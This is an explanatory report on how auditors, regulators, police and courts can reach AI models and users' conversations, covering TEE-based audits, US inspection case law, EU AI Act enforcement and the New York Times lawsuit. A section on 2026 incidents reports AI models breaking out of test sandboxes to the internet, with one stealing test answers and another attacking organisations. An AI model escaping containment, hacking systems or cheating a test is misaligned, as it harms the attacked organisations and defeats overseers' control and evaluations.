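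The auditor can often avoid reading most of the conversations. To check whether the agent opened records it didn't need, the auditor could write a program that compares the patient number in each referral letter with the records the agent opened. The hospital would run the program on its own machines and report, say, that 3 of 4,100 sessions did not match. Its privacy officer could then show the auditor those three sessions with the names removed. The hospital could leave out sessions it wanted to hide, so the auditor should compare the total with the provider's usage records.

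### Keeping the model and the test secret from each other

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models, and auditors worry that companies will see their test questions and train models to answer them. *Ensuring Mutual Privacy is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy and argues that current arrangements do particularly little to protect the evaluator. For instance, an auditor who sends queries through the company's service gives the company a copy of every question.

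An attested audit runs the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that the auditor and the model's provider don't see each other's material. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype. First, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test. The TEE then proves which software it is running, and the auditor and provider both check the proof. The provider sends the TEE its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and marking code. The TEE decrypts both, runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.

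A hospital that uses the service can later ask for proof that the answers it receives come from the model that earned that score. This guards against a company submitting a well-behaved model for testing and selling a different one, which is hard to detect from the answers alone.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, on an Amazon TEE without a graphics processor. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor.

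| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same processor power without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the graphics processor. The TEE roughly doubled the cost of using an ordinary processor, bringing it to about 48 times the cost of the graphics processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the two set-ups without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a graphics processor with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

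Auditing a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) has limits besides cost. The provider and the auditor both have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Running the audit on several manufacturers' TEEs would make a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model or the test. If a large model has to be compressed for the audit, the score describes the compressed copy, which may behave differently from the original. The provider can't examine the test, so if it thinks the test is unfair, someone such as the regulator must be able to hear its objection. The method suits tests with a numerical result and can't replace an interview or a search through training records.

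### Settling disputes and publishing the findings

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. The committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's structure. An arbitrator chosen by both sides would be more convincing, particularly when the dispute is about what the public may know.

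Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found serious deception in one of those models and none in the released ones, the public report could not mention the finding, but the board's committee would receive the full version. Transluce's account of how the restrictions affected its conclusions is therefore the best place for readers to start.

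Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. In September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it needs a fixed end date. Otherwise the company could postpone publication by never finishing the repair.

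Anthropic had already accepted a comparable review as one of four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then a public report that disclosed only the non-public information the companies had approved. Despite this limit, the review covered whole companies, and METR can repeat it without waiting for a new model. METR has since published a separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds better AI, so cooperating does not guarantee a company a favorable result.

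The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 OpenAI gave it versions with some safeguards switched off and let it read the reasoning of the software that monitored conversations. The institute is a government body and does not depend on the companies for money, but it depends on them for this access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

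### Testing without the company's permission

A researcher turned away by every company can still open an account and test a model as an ordinary customer. But trying to defeat a model's safeguards usually breaks the company's terms, so the company can close the account. In the United States, the researcher may also fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, or a copyright claim for bypassing technical protections.

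Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also agree not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still cut off their access halfway through a study.

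A company's promise not to sue an auditor does not bind prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told them not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but a study of whether a model is biased may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting people who test generative AI for problems such as bias from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing access controls.

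The main objection to admitting outside auditors is that criminals could pretend to be researchers, and a provider can't tell the two apart from their requests alone. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, so that providers don't choose their own critics. A researcher could register an account and a test plan with a university, and the provider could ask the university about suspicious activity before closing the account. Researchers should lose this protection if they keep other people's data or go well beyond the plan.

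Even with these protections, a researcher can test only the claims that can be checked with queries. The provider's promise covers only the provider's own systems. A researcher who tested the hospital's live agent could cancel a patient's appointment or expose a medical record, and would need the hospital's permission first. Without that permission, the researcher should build a copy of the agent with invented patients and test that.

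## Inspecting without the company's agreement

An outside auditor can see only what a company agrees to show. A public authority can go further if a law lets it demand access and penalise a refusal. American courts settled how to control that power decades ago, in disputes over inspections of flats, warehouses and junkyards. The EU's AI Act now gives officials similar powers over AI companies.

### Refusal, review and a limited warrant

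In 1967 the US Supreme Court ruled in two cases that, except in an emergency, inspectors who are refused entry must normally get a warrant, and that a city may not punish someone for insisting on one. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant who repeatedly refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the owner of a locked warehouse had refused entry to a fire inspector. The Court sided with both men under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

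An inspector can get this administrative warrant more easily than police can get a criminal one, because it doesn't require suspicion of the particular building. After *Camara*, a judge could approve an inspection based on the age of the buildings in an area or the time since the last visit. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied this to workplace safety. The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused entry to an inspector whose agency had selected the firm without any complaint against it. The Court required a warrant, but said the agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general and neutral plan.

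In this procedure, the inspector first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, someone independent reviews the inspector's reasons, and the inspector then returns with an order limited to a particular place and purpose. A refusal therefore delays the inspection and forces the inspector to justify it, but does not prevent it.

Closely regulated trades are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicles without a warrant, and the Supreme Court allowed it because people who enter a closely regulated trade can expect less privacy. The government must still have a substantial interest in regulating the trade and must need to inspect without warrants. The law must also give owners notice that they may be inspected and limit the time, place and scope of inspections.

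*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the closest case to AI because it concerned a business's records about other people. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotel keeper who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before being penalised. Police could still order a hotel to produce its register and guard the register against tampering while the hotel challenged the order. The Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such trades: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard.

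An AI provider's stored conversations resemble the hotel's register. Congress could probably make AI companies open their records to inspectors if the law provided for quick independent review. Without that review, the law would depend on courts adding AI to the four trades, which seems unlikely while the US has no long-standing system of licensing and inspecting AI companies. The hotels, not their guests, brought the case in *Patel*, and the hospital's patients would likewise have to rely on the hospital or its provider to challenge a demand.

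### The EU's steps from a request to a recall

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The Commission still prefers to begin with voluntary talks, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

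The formal process usually starts with a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials demand the documents a provider must keep and anything else they need to assess its compliance. They must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including source code.

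Detailed rules for these evaluations came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and its internal state while it answers, which evaluators may also modify. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, or more, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, whereas OpenAI's invited assessors have much less access.

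The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the provider from learning the test questions, but it removes a record that could show whether officials looked at something outside their purpose.

After an evaluation, the European Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious risk. *Article 93* also lets it restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the rules.

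### Separate powers over finished AI systems

Different powers apply to products built on a model. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, can obtain the documents and training data for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows them to see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If an authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

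The European Commission's *Article 75* generally makes the AI Office the sole supervisor when one company builds both the model and the product. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act added powers to inspect such companies on site. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

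Some countries require a judge's permission for such an entry. The judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. This advance check is therefore narrower than the one the Idaho plumbing firm got, since an American judge would ask why the agency had chosen that business.

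Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act do not give the Commission the power to enter a provider's premises, such as its data centre. If a provider refuses access to a general-purpose model, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's sale. The entry power for finished products applies only within the EU, so it would not cover a model running in Texas.

### Who evaluates, and what the company can contest

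The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of a 60-person Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but organisations such as Apollo Research and METR would have to explain their current arrangements with OpenAI. A strict approach could exclude many of the people who know these models best, because few organisations do this work.

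The provider can object that an expert lacks the required independence or knowledge, but the Commission may dismiss an expert on this ground only if the provider's evidence proves it "manifestly and unequivocally". The provider therefore cannot veto the choice of expert, whereas OpenAI can reject individual members of its assessors' staff.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings cite, with confidential details removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file under secrecy rules.

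A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision demanding access, but filing a case does not automatically suspend the demand. Unless the court suspends it, the provider may have to open its model before judges have ruled on its objection. The Los Angeles hotels won their case because the law they challenged also required them to comply before a judge had reviewed their objection.

### Whether inspectors can reach customers' data

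Neither Article 92 nor the detailed rules mention customers' conversations. Evaluators can often avoid them, for example by using invented prompts to test whether a model helps people write malicious software. But evaluators with access to the hosting computers might be able to read stored conversations, and officials who ask how a provider monitors misuse may want to see real cases.

The AI Act does not require officials to get the customer's consent before gaining access. It leaves the GDPR in force, as the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya shows, so officials must also follow the GDPR's limits on handling personal data. To check whether a provider's staff investigate alerts promptly, officials should need only the times of each alert and response, not patients' names or the words of the conversation.

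Under Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company it supervises to preserve data needed to assess compliance. Such an order could conflict with a promise of zero data retention, so a provider should mention this possibility in its contracts. The AI Office can use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act.

If the hospital is independent of the provider, a national authority would normally supervise the hospital's use of the agent, and the AI Office would supervise the provider. Both might ask for records of the same incident, and the provider and hospital could then together disclose more than either authority needs. The two authorities should agree on a single request where they can.

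### The cost of refusing

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for refusing access to a model as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

The maximum is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. For a provider with a turnover of €40 million, 3% is €1.2 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover. The 3% and €15 million limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

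Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes that under the Act's general penalties, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, but the Commission must keep each fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A small provider is therefore unlikely to pay the full €15 million for a late reply.

A €600 million fine is about 11 days' revenue for the large provider, which might prefer to pay if an evaluation would reveal something that could cost it much more. The threat of losing the European market should worry it more than the fine. As written, Article 93 does not require the Commission to complete an evaluation before restricting or withdrawing a model, so a provider could not protect its sales simply by preventing the evaluation.

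### The 2026 break-ins and the research exemption

Two sets of incidents have given the Commission its first serious test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, two of OpenAI's models, including one called Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke in to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic reported that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By September it had disclosed four such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

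Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission's first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

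*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the break-ins happened during research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach argue that both sets of incidents fall within this exclusion.

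The Commission could reply that the exclusion covers only testing before a model's release, so it would not apply to Sol if OpenAI had already released Sol when the test took place. The exclusion would then cover only the other model, if it was still unreleased. The Commission could also argue that this was testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. This argument is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, and the companies had intended to keep the models inside one.

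The Commission could also focus on the companies' precautions instead of the tests. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that this duty can include work done before release, and that the EU's voluntary code of practice covers a model's whole life. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

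This argument is most convincing for a model already on the market, because its provider clearly has duties under the Act. For a model the provider never released, the Commission would have to explain why a duty that depends on release applied during a test. OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face break-in happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties already applied.

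Even if the exemption prevents a fine for the break-ins, officials may still be able to open an inquiry, because they need information about the tests to decide whether the exemption applies. A company that lied in its answers could face a separate fine.

### Models used only inside the company

The research exemption leads to a larger gap because a company can use a model for months, perhaps to write code or design its next model, without selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and expect the most advanced systems to appear inside AI companies first. These systems may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers than the versions customers use.

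The AI Act treats a company's internal use of systems and models differently. It applies to a system that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, the Act refers only to placing it on the market. Its preamble also says that the duties for models should not apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights.

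Pistillo gives two reasons why the Act might still apply. Companies usually build a model into a larger system before their staff use it, and putting that system into service internally can bring the model within the rules. The Commission's guidelines also list use in a company's internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, reads Article 2(8) as excluding only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the research exclusion would stop covering a coding agent once a company's engineers relied on it for ordinary work.

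If a company's staff use the model in California, the company may also argue that it has not put anything into service in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act could apply if the company sends the system's output to staff in a European office who use it. But the company could probably avoid that by keeping the work in California.

Officials also have to know that an internal model exists before they can ask about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal models don't generate the user complaints, press reports and outside research that released products do. Internal systems can also change continuously, so an evaluation may soon be out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to verify that companies have disclosed all their relevant training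 runs.

It would help to require companies to register internal models above a certain level of capability, and to protect employees who report unregistered ones. Officials could compare the register with a company's purchases of computing power. The comparison could show them where to ask questions, though it would not reveal what each model does.

### American proposals and their critics

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to summarise the risks of their internal models every quarter. Kwon and Casper report that companies must also notify the authorities of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law lets officials verify the summaries independently, so officials have to rely on the companies' honesty.

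A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by requiring developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request. But Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement depends on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody. A company that kept a model in its own custody would have a duty to cooperate but might face no penalty for refusing.

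Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a company could see models it never released, which would address the main weakness of the federal bill.

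According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the rule only to the most capable models and having the government choose the evaluators. But the objection is a poor argument for leaving access voluntary, because the same large companies would then decide what outsiders see.

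The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would apply to existing systems. To enforce a ban, officials would still have to inspect unreleased models for the prohibited traits.

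Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Any replacement that penalised companies for refusing inspectors would have to take account of *Patel*. It could give a company a few days to challenge the demand before a judge, while requiring it to preserve its models and logs immediately so that it could not use the delay to delete evidence.

### Shielding secrets during chemical weapons inspections

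Arms control offers a way to protect secrets without allowing a refusal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, one member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another. The inspected state cannot refuse, although the treaty organisation's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. The inspected state can use "managed access" to cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No state has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested in a real dispute. An AI law could similarly let a provider mask patients' names or keep its weights on its own machines, provided that it gave inspectors another way to answer their question.

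## Answering demands from police and courts

Inspectors enforcing the AI Act check whether a company is obeying the rules, while police and litigants more often want evidence it holds about someone else. After the hospital's night-time alarm, a detective might ask the provider for the agent's conversations. A valid demand needs no consent from the hospital, the clerk or the patients. Their protection therefore depends largely on how carefully the provider reads the demand.

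### What each kind of demand can reach

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act requires stronger grounds for more revealing data.

| Demand | What the authorities need | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation, usually without a judge's prior approval | Name, address, payment details, login times |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other account records, such as detailed usage logs |
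| Search warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Conversations and files |
| Preservation request | A written request | Nothing yet, but the provider must keep what it has for 90 days |
| Emergency request | The provider's good-faith belief that someone faces death or serious injury | Whatever the emergency requires, if the provider agrees |

The Act's text still lets the government obtain some older messages without a warrant. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for email, and providers now generally insist on one. Under a policy that took effect in January, OpenAI (2026) releases conversations to American police only with a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies.

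### From the demand to the disclosure

If the detective sends the provider a subpoena for "all records" of the hospital's account, the provider should first confirm that the sender is genuine. In 2021, hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to get customers' addresses and phone numbers from Apple and Meta.

The provider then works out which data the document covers. A subpoena covers the hospital's billing details and login times but not its conversations. The detective can apply for a warrant and ask the provider to preserve the conversations in the meantime, which matters if the provider would otherwise delete them after 30 days. Under zero data retention, there may be nothing to preserve.

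OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids it, as when a court has issued a nondisclosure order. It may also withhold notice if notice could endanger someone or would be counterproductive, for instance if a thief controls the account. In the hospital's case, the provider could avoid alerting a thief by writing to the privacy officer instead of the account's address. Anthropic goes further and asks agencies to approach its customer directly where possible. The hospital can then raise medical secrecy itself, although the clerk may still not be told.

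The provider can often do the most good by narrowing a demand. A warrant for the requests that set off the alarm does not need to cover a month of referral letters, and the provider can ask the detective or the judge to limit it to one night and one login. Sometimes police know what a user typed but not which account they used. In a 2025 child-abuse investigation, US agents who had learned two of a suspect's ChatGPT prompts got a warrant for the data of whoever had typed them. Distinctive prompts may point to a single user, but a demand for everyone who asked about patient-records software would include hospital technicians across the country.

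Finally, the provider discloses only what the narrowed demand requires. It records who asked, on what authority, what it sent and whether it told the customer.

In civil cases, the Act has no exception that lets a public communication service hand over message content in response to a subpoena alone. In its April rules for civil requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users where legally possible and appropriate. It may also object if a litigant could have obtained the chats from the opponent who wrote them. If the litigant asks the opponent instead, someone who knows what the chats contain can contest the request.

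### Demands from another country

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must disclose data it controls in response to an American warrant, even if the data is stored abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign order does not by itself justify disclosure, so a provider holding German patients' letters could face an American order to disclose them and a European objection to doing so.

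Requests in the other direction used to depend mainly on mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain evidence through the second country's courts, a process that can take months. The United States now has agreements with Britain and Australia that let their authorities send certain orders directly to American companies. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company, and under its January policy, police from other countries must go through Irish legal channels in most cases. Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one member state to order data directly from covered services in another, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, so it may cover a chatbot that keeps a history.

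### How many demands arrive

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives counts for the first half of 2026. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic for the previous half-year also give the number of times each company disclosed data, which appears in brackets.

| Government requests | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 224 (146) | 620 | 20 (7) |
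| Conversations or files | 75 (62) | 146 | 2 (2) |
| Emergencies | 10 (1) | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, and its total later rose from 309 to 794 in six months. The number of users also grew, so the increase doesn't prove that police have become more interested in each user. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten emergency requests, which suggests that it reviews them carefully.

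Companies report US national security demands separately, and the law allows them to publish only broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025, so it may have received none, or more than the number of requests for conversations it received from ordinary police. The tables also leave out civil lawsuits, one of which exposed far more conversations than all these requests combined.

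### The New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT repeats their articles word for word. Users' conversations could show how often it does, but OpenAI was deleting some conversations at users' request.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had already objected to what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and pointed to privacy laws that provide for deletion, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order* (2025). OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered deleted chats on the free, Plus, Pro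 and Team plans, as well as business traffic without zero data retention. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with zero data retention.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of a few users, but people also delete chats about illness or divorce.

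One user, Hunt, asked to join the case to defend users' privacy. Judge Wang refused, calling the privacy question a "collateral issue" in a copyright dispute, according to *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. Users therefore had no veto and no lawyer of their own in the case. OpenAI argued for them, but it also had an interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents.

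OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the parties. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the older data, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to continue preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. In October OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data it had kept.

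A second dispute was over which conversations the publishers could read. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then sought 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The publishers wanted the whole sample, and in November Judge Wang agreed with them.

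In its appeal to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might be relevant. OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls because nobody had first picked out the relevant ones.

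Judge Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Judge Wang had weighed users' privacy and found it sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. No rule required her to choose the least intrusive method. The wiretaps in *Rajaratnam* were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. Chats that copied nothing from the articles could still matter because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence.

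OpenAI's later conduct supports the last point. In September 2026 it asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies on the sample to show that copying is rare. OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. That rate means little without the millions of chats in which no reproduction was found, and the publishers could hardly be expected to accept it if only OpenAI had controlled the search.

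The privacy reasoning is weaker. Removing names does not always hide the writer. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches under numbers instead of names, and New York Times reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia. People tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls intended to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant chats. These controls reduce the risk of a leak, but the court could also have had a neutral expert run both sides' searches and give the lawyers only the matches and the totals.

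In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, dating from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). OpenAI had only recently discovered them, and the parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). That summer the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI over its handling of the evidence, and OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The fair use question was still undecided on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

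### Whether a chat with an AI is privileged

A privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of evidence, even when a court could otherwise order their disclosure. Altman has called for a privilege covering AI chats, but American law does not have one. Users have instead argued that the protections for legal work cover their chats, and two federal courts reached different results in February 2026.

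In *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used the consumer version of Claude to work out his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, ruled that prosecutors could use the resulting documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. He had also used Claude on his own initiative, and the judge left open whether the ruling would have been different if a lawyer had told him to use it.

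In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make her hand over the material. Work prepared for a lawsuit normally loses its protection if the litigant shows it to an opponent, and the judge considered ChatGPT a tool, not a person to whom the woman had disclosed anything.

The rulings differ in large part because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for the work. But the judges also disagreed about how the law should treat typing to a chatbot. In Rakoff's view, a user can lose a privilege because the provider has the right to read or disclose chats, so the terms a hospital accepts for safety monitoring could affect its position in a later lawsuit. Neither ruling binds other courts. A hospital that wants AI help with a legal dispute should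 have its lawyers direct the work and use a service whose contract promises confidentiality.

### When monitoring should lead to a police report

So far the authorities have made the first move. A provider that finds something alarming has to decide whether to make it.

US law requires companies to report only apparent child sexual exploitation, and the reports go to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known images. The law does not require companies to search for this material, partly because courts might treat a company forced to search as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to the scan.

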